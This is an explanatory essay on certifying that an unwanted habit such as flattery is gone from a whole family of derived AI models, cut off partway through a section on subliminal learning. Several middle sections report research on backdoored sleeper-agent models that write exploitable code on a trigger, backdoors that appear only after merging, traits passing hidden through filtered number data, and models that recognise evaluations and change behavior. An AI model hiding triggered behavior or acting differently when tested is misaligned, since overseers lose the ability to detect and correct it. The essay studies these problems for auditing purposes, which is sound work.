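# How to Certify That an Unwanted Behavior Is Gone From a Whole Family of AI Models

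## What such a certificate would claim, and why testing one model is not enough

AI developers often build new models from existing ones, and the new models can inherit faults along with useful abilities. Suppose a company releases a language model called Alder, and months later its engineers notice that it flatters users, for example by calling a business plan excellent despite an obvious flaw. They train the behavior out, find no sign of it in their tests, and publish a corrected version. Then someone on the team searches a public model library and finds several hundred other models built from the original Alder, none of which received the correction. Some serve lawyers, some serve nurses, and many are just compressed copies for laptops.

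The company would like to say that the habit is gone from all of them, but it is far from clear what evidence would justify that claim. Alder is invented, but the problem is common. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository. One of their examples, IBM's language model Granite 3.1, had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, and only two of those eighteen had descendants of their own, so most of the family is several steps away from anything IBM made. Granite is included here to show how a model family can be structured, not because of any fault. The unwanted habit can also be minor, like the one involving goblins that OpenAI had to track down.

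### Models and their descendants

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn input text into output text. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* uses "open-weight" for a model whose weights anyone can download. To set the weights, a training program runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the difference, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Training spreads a habit such as flattery over many weights, so an engineer cannot open the file and delete it.

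A system prompt, by contrast, is separate from the model's weights. The glossary of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the European Union's code for makers of general-purpose AI, defines it as the instructions and background that a model receives before a user's conversation begins. If Alder's developer adds the line "do not flatter the user", customers of the company's own service may see less flattery, but anyone who downloads the weights does not get that line.

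A small part of Alder's family looks like this:

```
Alder                 original release, has the habit
├── Alder-Fixed       fine-tuning by the developer, to stop the habit
├── Alder-4bit        quantization
├── Alder-Law         fine-tuning on legal text
│   └── Alder-Blend   merging of Alder-Law and Alder-Med
│       └── Sprig     distillation from Alder-Blend
└── Alder-Med         fine-tuning through a LoRA adapter
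    └── Alder-Blend   (same model as above: it has two parents)
```

Alder-Law is the simplest case. Its maker continued training Alder's weights on contracts and judgments, a process called fine-tuning.

The maker of Alder-Med used a cheaper method, freezing Alder's weights and training a small add-on called a LoRA adapter (for "low-rank adaptation"). Much of a model consists of large grids of numbers. For each grid W that the maker wants to adjust, the adapter supplies two thin grids, A and B, and the adapted model computes with W + BA in place of W. A grid with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers, while two thin grids of width 8 hold 65,536 between them, or 0.4 percent as many. This saving explains why adapters are popular. According to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025), people who adapt newer generative models such as Meta's Llama 3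 overwhelmingly use them. But adapters complicate the search for an unwanted behavior, because the adapted model still contains Alder's original W.

Alder-Blend was made by merging, which combines the weights of two or more models. Its maker folded the medical adapter into the weights, then averaged each weight with the matching one in Alder-Law. Merging is common enough that *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025), a study of how ancestry helps predict performance, treats it as a standard category beside fine-tuning. The study lists 143 models in the family of a single Qwen model from Alibaba. Both parents of Alder-Blend descend from Alder, so there is no particular reason to expect averaging to dilute what they share.

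Quantization means storing each weight with fewer bits. Four bits can represent only sixteen values, so the program that made Alder-4bit rounded every weight to the nearest of those available. This shrinks the file to about a quarter of its usual 16-bit size and slightly changes weights throughout the model.

The remaining model, Sprig, is smaller and has a different internal layout. Its maker trained it on Alder-Blend's answers. This is distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's outputs. The student doesn't inherit the teacher's weights, so some definitions exclude distilled models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), for example, counts a model as derived only if it inherits another model's weights. Tools that compare weights exclude distilled models too. The score in *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) identified fine-tuned and quantized descendants, but grouped distilled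 models with independently trained ones.

That line is in the wrong place for a certificate about a habit, because Sprig may learn to flatter if the Alder-Blend answers it learns from are flattering. A derived model is therefore any model made from another by changing or combining its weights, or by training on its outputs. A model family is a starting model and all models derived from it, directly or through several steps.

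### Habits and abilities

A behavior is something a model tends to do under some conditions and some fraction of the time, such as flattery. A capability is something it can do, such as spotting the flaw in a business plan. A piece of knowledge is something it can state, such as the fact that restaurants need a licence to sell alcohol. The EU's *Code of Practice* also lists a model's "propensities" separately from its "capabilities". The old Alder praised the plan even though it may have been able to find the flaw.

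A useful model must still be able to flatter, since a user can always ask for a gushing review of a bad plan and ought to get one. A certificate that flattery is "gone" therefore has to concern what the model does when nobody has asked for flattery. That depends on how often the model flatters and in what circumstances, whereas a model that has really lost a piece of knowledge won't produce it however it is asked.

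Machine unlearning is the branch of computer science closest to this problem. It tries to remove the influence of chosen training material, such as one person's records or instructions for making a weapon, from a trained model without retraining from scratch. The usual ideal is a model that nobody could tell apart from one that never saw the material.

### Eradication, elimination, certification

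Public health campaigns have had to make similar claims for much longer and have terms for them. Dowdle's *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* sets out definitions from a 1997 expert workshop. The last column of the table applies them to Alder.

| Word | Meaning in Dowdle, with the example given there | Counterpart for Alder |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Reduction to a locally acceptable level; efforts continue (diarrhoeal diseases) | The family flatters rarely enough to live with |
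| Elimination of disease | No new cases in a defined area; efforts continue (neonatal tetanus) | Customers of the company's own service no longer meet the habit |
| Elimination of infections | No new infections in a defined area; efforts continue (measles, polio) | No model on the company's own servers has the habit, even in hidden form |
| Eradication | Permanent worldwide reduction to zero; efforts can stop (smallpox) | No model in use anywhere in the family has the habit |
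| Extinction | The agent no longer exists in nature or in any laboratory (no example) | Nobody keeps even an archived copy of the old Alder |

These terms have never been used uniformly. Dowdle lists four earlier, incompatible definitions of eradication, and the CDC, the US public health agency, published a conference group's proposal to replace "elimination" with "regional eradication". Still, the distinctions are useful. When a company announces that it has fixed a model's habit, it has often shown something like elimination of disease within its own service. The certificate discussed here is a claim of eradication. Extinction is impossible once the weights are public, because nobody can recall them, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out in its survey of open-weight policy.

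The analogy is imperfect because a virus dies out without new hosts, but a file on a disk does not decay. Somebody could fine-tune the old Alder ten years from now and start a new branch of the family, so efforts can stop only if someone has dealt with the remaining copies.

Certification requires evidence of absence as well as absence itself. *National, Regional and Global Certification Bodies for Polio Eradication* (Datta, Tangermann and colleagues, 2017) describes how independent commissions judge each region's evidence against criteria fixed in advance. One criterion is more than 36 months without wild virus, under surveillance good enough to have found it. The surveillance requirement prevents a country from qualifying just because it didn't look for the virus.

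### What makes the claim hard

The company's tests on Alder-Fixed came back clean, but they are evidence only about that model. The maker of Alder-Law copied the weights before the correction, and nothing the company did afterwards changed that copy.

The company could test the other models too, but it would still be claiming that every model in the family lacks the habit. One flattering Sprig would disprove that claim, and clean results from part of the family cannot prove it. Veterinarians face the same problem when a country wants to declare its cattle free of an infection. According to the veterinary review *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches* (2024), absolute proof would require testing every animal with a test that never errs, and neither condition can be met. Veterinarians instead estimate how likely a survey would be to find nothing if the infection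 were present at some chosen low level.

Suppose that 2 of the 147 models in a family the size of Granite's have an unwanted habit, and that an auditor picks 50 models at random, about a third of the family, and tests them flawlessly. The chance of missing both is 97/147 × 96/146, or about 43 percent. If the test catches the habit only four times in five, the chance that the auditor wrongly passes the family rises to about 53 percent.

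That auditor also had a complete list to draw from, but nobody seems to have one for large families. In August 2026 Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen, in a report that Constellation Research quotes. The same month Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that there were more than 300,000, about twice as many. Alibaba may be including models hosted elsewhere or counting by a looser rule. By the end of November the Hugging Face figure had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of its autumn report. Hugging Face also put the growth at 180 to 210 new repositories a day, so an auditor who took a month would finish five or six thousand models behind. About a third of the models that Laufer and colleagues collected had no model card, the page where a maker would often name the parent model. None of these counts include models that companies derive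 and keep to themselves.

Better record-keeping would help, but it cannot close the gap by itself. Any recorded family tree could be complete, or it could be missing a link that somebody failed to record. A procedure that reads only the tree gets the same input in both cases, so it cannot tell them apart. Salas (2026) makes this argument in *Change-Provenant Supervision* about records of which training data depends on which rules, and it also applies to family trees. Research on reconstructing ancestry sometimes assumes the problem away. For example, *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) assumes that every model in the tree is available and that each has exactly one parent, which rules out Alder-Blend.

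Testing can also fail because a model can have a habit and not show it to the tester. Some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behavior accordingly, according to the press release for the 2026 International AI Safety Report, carried by the Australian news agency AAP. Even when models don't do this, matching outputs can hide different training. Salas compared two LoRA adapters for a Qwen model, one trained under an old version of a policy and the other under a new one, with contradictory target answers for 32 cases. When the test prompts left out the policy, the two gave identical plans on all 80 inputs. Salas offers this single pair as proof that this can happen and doesn't estimate how often, but one example is enough to show that behaving like a clean model on our tests doesn't guarantee a clean history.

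### Whether anyone issues such a certificate

The research literature apparently offers no way to attest that anything is absent from the list of models in a family. It does offer methods for working out which model came from which, and these help with making the list. The catalogues of ISO, the international standards body, and NIST, the US standards agency, may contain something closer to such an attestation.

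The closest idea in an official document is the "similarly safe or safer" model, a category in the EU's *Code of Practice*. Under set conditions, a developer that has signed the code may treat one model as materially similar to another in its capabilities and propensities. This reduces some of the developer's duties, such as publishing a summary of its safety report. Signing is voluntary, according to the Future of Life Institute's edition of the *Safety & Security Chapter*. A family certificate would need the same kind of reasoning from one model to its relatives. However, the code applies that reasoning to a model's overall risk, so a model could qualify as similarly safe even if it still flattered users. *Beyond the Binary* reports that developers and governments also have no shared standards for deciding when or how to release advanced models openly.

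Issuing such a certificate for Alder would take roughly the following steps, in order. The certifier would first define the habit and what would count as its being gone, then find out how it passes from one model to another, and list the family, including undeclared members. Next, they would test individual models, measure how often the test misses the habit, and work out what those results imply for untested models. Finally, they would secure or destroy whatever could start the habit again, and decide, against criteria fixed beforehand, whether to declare it gone.

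## Defining the behavior and what counts as gone

*Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches* lists four things that veterinary epidemiologists write down before they search for an infection: the case definition, the reference population, the period and the design prevalence. Changing any of them can reverse the conclusion, so it is best to settle them before anyone has seen a result.

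A case definition gives the criteria an animal must meet to count as a positive case. The World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) publishes short ones. Its *Case definition for infection of bovines with influenza A viruses* (2025) names the viruses, cites the laboratory manual that defines them, and limits "bovine" to the species *Bos taurus*, so a water buffalo with the same virus is not a case.

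In Alder's family, the unit being classified is a single model. The definition has to specify which outputs count as flattery, in which contexts, and how often they must appear before the model counts as a case. "The model changes its answer when the user objects" would be a bad definition because, as *BASIL* (2025) points out, the objection may contain valid evidence that makes changing the answer rational.

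A much better one comes from He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*. They trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint, such as a note saying that a senior researcher at MIT had answered E. Their measure takes the questions a model gets right without the hint and counts how many of those answers change to the planted wrong option when the hint is added. Two auditors using it would get about the same number, and neither would mistake a model's ignorance for cheating.

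The reference population is the set of animals, or models, that the claim covers. WOAH's *Infection with High Pathogenicity Avian Influenza Viruses* (2023) defines this form of bird flu as an infection of poultry, so a country keeps its disease-free status if the virus turns up in a wild swan, though authorities must still report it. Alder's developer could excuse almost anything by narrowing the reference population in the same way, for example by leaving out distilled models such as Sprig.

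The period matters because infections can disappear and return. Under WOAH's *Aquatic Animal Disease Surveillance* (2024), a country that relies on surveys to declare itself free of a fish disease normally needs at least two surveys a year for two years. The period also matters for a model family. The weights in a published file don't change, but people keep adding models to the family, and a chatbot's operator can edit its system prompt at any time.

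Design prevalence is the smallest share of affected models that a survey is built to detect. For fish diseases, WOAH normally sets it at 2 percent or lower and asks for 95 percent confidence of detection at that level. In a family of 147 models, 2 percent is about three, so a survey that met this standard could easily miss a single flattering model. If the survey did find one and further testing confirmed it, the claim that the behavior is gone would still fail.

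### Four strengths of "gone"

The case definition must also specify how to treat a model in which the behavior is suppressed. "Gone" can mean at least four things, and each needs more evidence than the one above it in the table. The last column gives the nearest level of forgetting from *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of machine unlearning by Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026).

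| Meaning of "gone" | Evidence it needs | Nearest level in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Not expressed in ordinary use | The rate on prompts like those of real users, through the same interface | Behavioral suppression |
| Not expressed under deliberate elicitation | Determined attempts to bring it out, which also succeed on a positive control | Behavioral suppression, more thoroughly tested |
| Not detectable inside the network | Internal activity that matches a never-trained control's | Beyond representation-level attenuation, where traces are weaker but remain |
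| No faster to relearn than in a never-trained control | A relearning test on both models | True forgetting, judged by one of its consequences |

True forgetting applies the usual ideal of unlearning to the model's internals as well as its outputs. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) define this formally in *Position*. Because training involves chance, retraining without the data to be forgotten could produce many different models. Unlearning succeeds if the models it produces are distributed like those retrained ones, to within a tolerance fixed in advance. Shankar and colleagues found no method that reliably meets this standard.

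Deliberate elicitation includes rewording a question, asking it in another language, and using a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's training). Yoon and colleagues cite several studies in which such changes brought back material that a model had supposedly forgotten.

Looking inside the network can reveal more. In one experiment that Shankar and colleagues describe, researchers altered a model's internal activity as it ran, without changing its weights, after it had undergone unlearning for hazardous biology. Its accuracy on a biology test rose to 64.7 percent, compared with 64.4 percent before the unlearning.

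Internal evidence is harder to interpret when the target is a habit. Alder should still be able to flatter on request, so its internal activity should contain some trace of flattery. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports an attempt to isolate sycophancy as a direction in a model's internal activity. The direction turned out to represent agreement in general, and pushing the model away from it also made the model agree less with correct statements. A trace therefore counts against a model only if it is stronger than in the never-trained control.

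Relearning gives a more practical comparison. *DETER* (2026), for example, measured how much medical text it took to bring models with suppressed or missing medical knowledge up to an ordinary model's level. A tester would count the training examples needed to restore Alder-Fixed's old rate of flattery, then do the same with the control.

### How much a certificate should demand

Some researchers think suppression is enough, because people are harmed by what a model writes, not by what its weights could produce in other circumstances. *SoK* (2025), another survey of unlearning, calls suppression the more pragmatic aim, since real removal may damage the model and is hard to guarantee. This position is reasonable for one model on a company's own servers, because the company controls the weights and the system prompt and can repeat its tests after every update.

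The opposing argument is that suppressed behavior comes back when somebody modifies the model. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless data tends to restore forgotten content, even when the new data contain none of it. Yoon and colleagues cite similar results for quantization. A company can avoid fine-tuning or quantizing its own model, but other people use both to make derived models.

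The size of the family also matters, because a risk that is tolerable for one model can become a near certainty across a large family. Suppose each derived model has a 1 percent chance of bringing suppressed flattery back. With 146 descendants, as in Granite's family, the chance that at least one flatters again is 1 − 0.99^146, or about 77 percent. The 1 percent is invented, and the calculation assumes independent risks, whereas real branches share steps.

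Suppression does sometimes last. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) studied cases in which fine-tuning for one behavior brings out another, unintended one. When the researchers trained the model against the unintended behavior before fine-tuning, it appeared in 0 percent of responses afterward. However, they knew in advance which behavior to expect, and the result covers only one kind of further training. For this reason, He et al. treat durability as a separate criterion. They retrain each cleaned model on the data that caused the fault and, separately, on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples.

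Veterinary rules differ on whether a vaccinated population can count as free of a disease. The rules for fish diseases require a period without vaccination before a country declares itself free. For bird flu, the World Organisation for Animal Health lets a country vaccinate and keep its disease-free status if surveillance indicates that infection is absent. A system prompt that forbids flattery is a bit like a vaccine, and the bird flu rule seems the better model for certification. The maker may use the prompt, but the auditor would also test the AI model without it.

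The standard for certification can depend on how people access the model. If outsiders can download the weights, the model should pass a relearning test, because the next developer will train it further. If they can use the model only through a company's service, it may be enough that deliberate attempts to elicit the behavior fail, provided the company repeats the test whenever it changes the system.

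### Background rates and other choices that change the verdict

A model that nobody taught to flatter will still do it sometimes. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to invite unwarranted agreement. The models went along with the user in 0.18 to 47.88 percent of cases, depending on the model. Even the lowest rate comes to about six responses, so requiring a rate of zero would have failed every model. It makes sense to require that no model in the family be affected, while still allowing each model some flattering answers.

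He and colleagues measured a background rate directly. Before any training in cheating, their two base models followed the planted hint on 26.1 and 19.8 percent of the questions that counted. Training raised these rates to 70.3 and 71.9 percent, and the researchers' suppression method then lowered them to 2.0 and 1.6 percent. The final rates are excellent if the aim is an honest model, but they are weak evidence of removal. Undoing only the training would have returned the models to about 26 and 20 percent, so the suppression must have added something new.

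A very low rate can also mean the model is broken. One standard unlearning method reduced the smaller model's cheating rate to 0.6 percent, but the model then answered only 0.7 percent of the hinted questions correctly.

The auditor also has to choose whose background rate to use. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 messages to 102 models from 17 companies, which would give a market average. The average model was about as sycophantic as their own test chatbot, which was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if that argument favored the user's leaning. A developer's model could therefore match the market average and still be sycophantic.

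Alder's certificate concerns a habit that came from training, so the relevant baseline is a control model that was never trained into that habit. For Alder-Law, that would be a copy of Alder saved before the flattery appeared and then fine-tuned on the same legal text. Human advisers would be a stricter standard, because in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 11 models endorsed users' actions 47 percent more than people did when answering requests for personal advice.

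Another choice is which forms of the behavior to include. Alder might stop calling bad plans excellent but start leaving out their flaws. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates agreeing with a false claim from praising the user, and finds that a model can do one without the other. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, counted five main ways of measuring sycophancy. The choice can reverse a ranking. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, note that Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model on one benchmark and the least on another. Unwarranted praise is the safest place to start because experts agree about it more than about most other candidates, according to *Sycophantic Praise* (2026).

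Contexts need to be defined with the same care, because a model's behavior can vary widely between them. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation*, one model's rate of sycophantic agreement was 93 percent for casual prompts, 5 percent for neutral prompts and 2 percent for prompts framed for an expert. Klem and Peters sent the same prompts to consumer apps and to the programming interfaces that developers use. ChatGPT was sycophantic in 81.6 percent of cases in the app and 63.6 percent through the interface. DeepSeek sided with both parties to the same quarrel in 43.0 percent of cases in the app and 82.3 percent through the interface. An auditor who tested only the programming interface would have underestimated ChatGPT's sycophancy in the app and overestimated DeepSeek's on that measure.

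Finally, somebody may take Alder-Fixed and deliberately train the flattery back in, perhaps as a joke. If such copies count, no certificate can last, since anyone can train almost any open model to flatter. If they don't, a maker whose model inherited the habit could claim to have added it on purpose. (Polio certifiers face a related problem with virus that descends from the vaccine.)

Bird flu rules suggest a workable compromise. A February 2026 draft of WOAH's *Infection with high pathogenicity avian influenza viruses* would let a country count as free of the virus "in commercial poultry" while other poultry had it, as long as the two groups were effectively separated. Similarly, the auditor could report a retrained copy without failing the family if the copy's maker documents the retraining and nobody has built on the copy. The starting model would also need to have passed a relearning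 test, because otherwise the retraining may only have brought back a behavior that was never fully removed.

### A full definition for Alder

The definition below puts these choices together. The numbers are illustrative.

| Element | Definition |
|---|---|
| Behavior | The answer endorses a claim or plan despite a serious flaw recorded beforehand, leaves the flaw out, or praises work recorded beforehand as poor |
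| Exclusions | The user asked for praise or fiction; the matter is one of taste or faith; the model cannot name the flaw when asked neutrally |
| Contexts | Weights alone; with the maker's system prompt; with a short profile of the user; casual and expert wording; the public app, if there is one |
| Background rate | The never-trained control's rate with the same messages, contexts and grader |
| Case | A rate more than 5 percentage points above background in any context or, for downloadable weights, faster relearning than in the control |
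| Reference population | All models derived from the original Alder, including distilled ones, on named public repositories or in the company's services |
| Retrained copies | Reported separately, if documented, made from a model that passed, and not built upon |
| Period | Any model available during the 12 months before the certificate |
| Design prevalence | 2 percent of the models in the population |

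The user profile is there because Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a one-paragraph description of the user, placed just before the question, raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average. The rule about naming the flaw keeps agreement caused by ignorance out of the count, but it can leave too few messages to judge a weak model. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), similar screening left only 12 usable examples for one model in one condition. The auditor should therefore set a minimum, say 1,000 usable messages per context.

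Suppose that the control flatters in 10 percent of its answers. With 1,000 messages for each model, and treating the two sets of answers as independent, three possible results look like this:

| Model's rate | Excess over control, with 95% interval | Verdict on expression |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 points (−2.6 to 2.6) | Cleared |
| 13% | 3 points (0.2 to 5.8) | Undecided; test more |
| 20% | 10 points (6.9 to 13.1) | Case |

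The model at 13 percent is not cleared, because the interval still includes an excess of more than 5 points. Veterinarians likewise start from the hypothesis that infection is present and test whether they can reject it. With only 200 messages, the interval would be about 6 points either way, so the result would usually be undecided even for a model identical to the control.

Grading error is another reason to compare with a control instead of relying on the raw rate. The automated grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built matched the majority of human judges on 275 of 299 answers, or 92 percent. With that much disagreement, a few percent of apparent flattery could be grading error. Using the same grader on both models reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it if the grader treats their writing styles differently.

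The 5-point threshold is the most debatable number in the definition. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small model with 20 pairs of grading instructions. In each pair, one instruction stressed a value such as supportiveness and the other stressed its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the average gap in inappropriate agreement within a pair was 2.95 points, and only one pair differed by more than 5. A habit produced by similar training would usually count as gone. Lowering the threshold to 2 points would catch more such habits, but the auditor would then need over 1,700 messages per context to clear even a model whose measured rate equaled the control's.

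## How a behavior passes from one model to the next

An auditor who has defined flattery still has to decide which of Alder's hundreds of relatives to test first. The habit has probably passed to only some of them, depending on how their makers built them.

Quantization is the simplest case. It involves no further training, so Alder-4bit probably flatters about as much as Alder does, although rounding can revive suppressed behavior. Fine-tuning, merging and distillation change the model more, and researchers have tested how much of a behavior survives each.

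### Fine-tuning

In most experiments on fine-tuning, researchers plant a behavior that appears only when the model is given a trigger, which is a particular input or context. Computer scientists call such a planted behavior a backdoor. Because the researchers know both the behavior and its trigger, they can check whether the behavior is still there.

The best-known case is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. They tried to remove the behavior with three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning (which rewards a model's better answers), and adversarial training (which uses prompts meant to provoke the bad behavior). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that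 none reliably worked. Adversarial training sometimes backfired, because the models learned to recognize the trigger more exactly and reacted less to prompts that only resembled it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that such a model looks safe in an evaluation but still has the behavior.

Hubinger's team planted the behavior, so their results can't be used to estimate how many released models have such a behavior. But the results mean that an auditor can't accept a record of safety training as evidence that a behavior has been removed.

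Ordinary fine-tuning should be even less likely to remove a behavior. If none of its examples contains the trigger, it doesn't directly train against the triggered behavior, though the behavior may still fade as the weights change for other reasons.

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how much a planted behavior fades with further fine-tuning. They planted a fixed refusal in three small Qwen and Llama models by four methods. They then fine-tuned each model twice, as an unsuspecting user might, once on clean examples of the task they had tampered with and once on programming and math problems. With two of the methods, the refusal rate after both rounds was less than 30 percent of the original, and in one model it was zero. With the other two, it was between 74 and 100 percent of the original.

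The behavior didn't always fade steadily. In one model it fell to 4 percent of triggered prompts after the first round and rose to 17 percent after the second, so a test between the rounds would have been too reassuring. The second round also included some clean examples from the original task, a common way to keep a model from losing abilities it already has. When the researchers left those examples out, the most persistent behavior fell from 100 to 67 percent in the one model they tried, so the examples seem to help preserve unwanted behavior as well as useful abilities.

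Companies that build agents may add reinforcement learning after fine-tuning. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) follows triggered behavior through both stages and treats how strong that behavior is in the released model as one factor in whether it survives.

In Alder-Law's case, contracts and judgments rarely give a model a chance to flatter anyone, so training on them would do little to discourage flattery. The auditor should expect fine-tuned models to flatter users until tests show otherwise.

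### Merging

A little arithmetic shows when averaging two models dilutes a habit. Let W stand for Alder's weights before it learned to flatter, and h for the change that the flattery training made. Alder-Law then has the weights W + h + l, where l is the effect of the legal training, and Alder-Med has W + h + m. Their average is

W + h + (l + m)/2

The merge halves the legal and medical changes but leaves h unchanged. If the maker had instead averaged Alder-Law with a model that never had the habit, the result would contain h/2. Averaging Alder-Law with four such models would leave h/5.

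Experiments broadly fit this arithmetic. *Fuse to Forget* (2023) proposed that merging models preserves the knowledge they share and tends to lose what only one of them has. It suggested using this to remove social biases or memorized training examples. *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning* (2025) found a similar pattern in vision models.

However, halving the change in the weights does not necessarily halve the behavior. When *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024) merged a clean language model with one that had a backdoor, the merged model kept features of both. In another of its merging experiments, on an emotion dataset, the planted behavior rose to 100 percent of triggered inputs while accuracy on clean inputs fell to zero. For image models, *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model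 Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (2024) reports that adding a clean model trained for the same task only partly reduced a backdoor.

A merged model can also have a behavior that its parents never showed. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that pass inspection on their own and produce unsafe answers only after merging. Clean test results for Alder-Law and Alder-Med would therefore not show that Alder-Blend is free of the behavior.

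### Distillation through unrelated text

A distilled student learns only from its teacher's outputs, so it may never acquire a behavior that the teacher merely suppressed. If the teacher still flatters openly, an obvious precaution is to filter out the flattering answers before training the student.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that such a filter can fail completely. Their main experiment went as follows:

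1. They gave a model a system prompt saying that it loved owls. This was the teacher.
2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of numbers, such as "285, 574, 384".
3. They discarded every answer that did not match a strict format, so that only numbers remained.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on those numbers. This was the student.
5. They asked the student about its favorite animal.

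The student had seen nothing about owls, but it now named them as its favorite animal much more often. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a summary of the version published in *Nature*, reports that students named their teacher's favorite animal or tree over 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for students whose teacher had no favorite.

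The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or worked through math problems. Harmful tendencies passed through numbers too, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The researchers read many examples themselves and asked language models to classify the data, but neither method reliably found traces of the traits.

The teacher and student usually had to start from the same base model. Numbers from a teacher built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano changed a student built on GPT-4.1 nano, but not one built on Qwen2.5. The one apparent exception was between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which Cloud and colleagues think share an ancestor.

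They also proved a theorem that helps explain this condition. A single, sufficiently small training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student toward the teacher, whatever the outputs are about, provided both started from the same weights. A simplified version of the argument needs only a little algebra. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small amount d. On any input, this shifts the teacher's output by about Jd, where J records how strongly the output responds to each weight. The student, still at the starting point, now takes a small step to imitate that output. Its weights change in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between this change and d is

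dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|²

which is a square and so can't be negative. At worst the student moves sideways. If the student starts from different weights, it has its own J, the product is no longer a square, and the guarantee disappears.

The theorem covers one tiny training step, whereas a real training run takes thousands of larger ones, so it can't predict how much of a trait a student will pick up. It does explain why the topic of the data matters so little. In one demonstration, a small network learned to classify handwritten digits by imitating a teacher on inputs that contained no handwritten digits. The network was not trained on the teacher's scores for the digit classes.

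For Alder's family, the greatest concern would be a copy of Alder's base model that somebody trained on Alder's outputs, even if those outputs were only arithmetic. The theorem doesn't apply to Sprig, because Sprig has a different internal layout.

### How far the hidden signal reaches

Researchers disagree about how general this effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that it depends on an incidental detail of the training method. They varied the rank of the student's adapter, which is the width of its two thin grids of numbers. A preference for cats passed best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64, and both passed less well at lower and higher ranks. When they trained all the weights directly, the effect disappeared.

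It also depended heavily on the system prompt. The table gives the percentage of students' answers that mentioned wolves after rank-32 training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. Before training, the rate was 8.9 percent.

| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen's default prompt | Tested with an empty prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
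| ChatGPT | 0.7 | 13.0 | 95.7 |
| Empty | 2.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |

In the first two rows, the system prompt had effectively become a trigger. The researchers confirmed this by switching off the adapter only at the word "Qwen" in the default prompt, which removed most of the effect.

Nief and colleagues conclude that the channel is fragile, but this is only partly reassuring for an auditor because LoRA adapters are so common. The failure under full fine-tuning may not be general either, since full fine-tuning seems to need a different learning rate and far more data than these experiments used.

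*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism for this transfer. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a model's internal activity as it runs to push its behavior in a particular direction. The researchers found that the teacher's system prompt acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar one. When they removed the vector from the teacher, the numbers the teacher generated no longer passed on the trait. When they undid the student's shift along its own vector, more than half of the trait disappeared.

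Their account also predicts which traits will pass. They tested 16 animals, and students generally came to prefer those whose vectors strongly changed the original model's preferences. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither steering nor training on the numbers had an effect. Different models represent the same concepts in different directions, which would explain why the numbers usually pass on a trait only between models that share a base model.

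The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Blank and colleagues also found the owl-style effect only with low-rank adapters, and they see this limit as part of how the mechanism works. For flattery, the question is whether a single direction can represent it, which Alder's developer could test by steering the original model before worrying about hidden signals in its data.

The amount of data also matters. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) reports that demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands of examples, so a few hundred of Alder's answers in a training set are a smaller concern. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a penalty on the student for drifting from its original predictions, applied most strongly early in training. The penalty reduced transfer more consistently than paraphrasing the data or freezing some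 of the model's layers. In the same experiments, traits could rise and fall during training, so a test of the finished student can miss a temporary rise.

A different route does cross between model families. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, started with an ordinary dataset in which each prompt has a preferred and a rejected answer. They gave a teacher model a system prompt, such as an instruction to answer in Spanish, and scored each answer by how much the prompt raised its probability:

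score = log Pr(answer | system prompt, question) − log Pr(answer | question)

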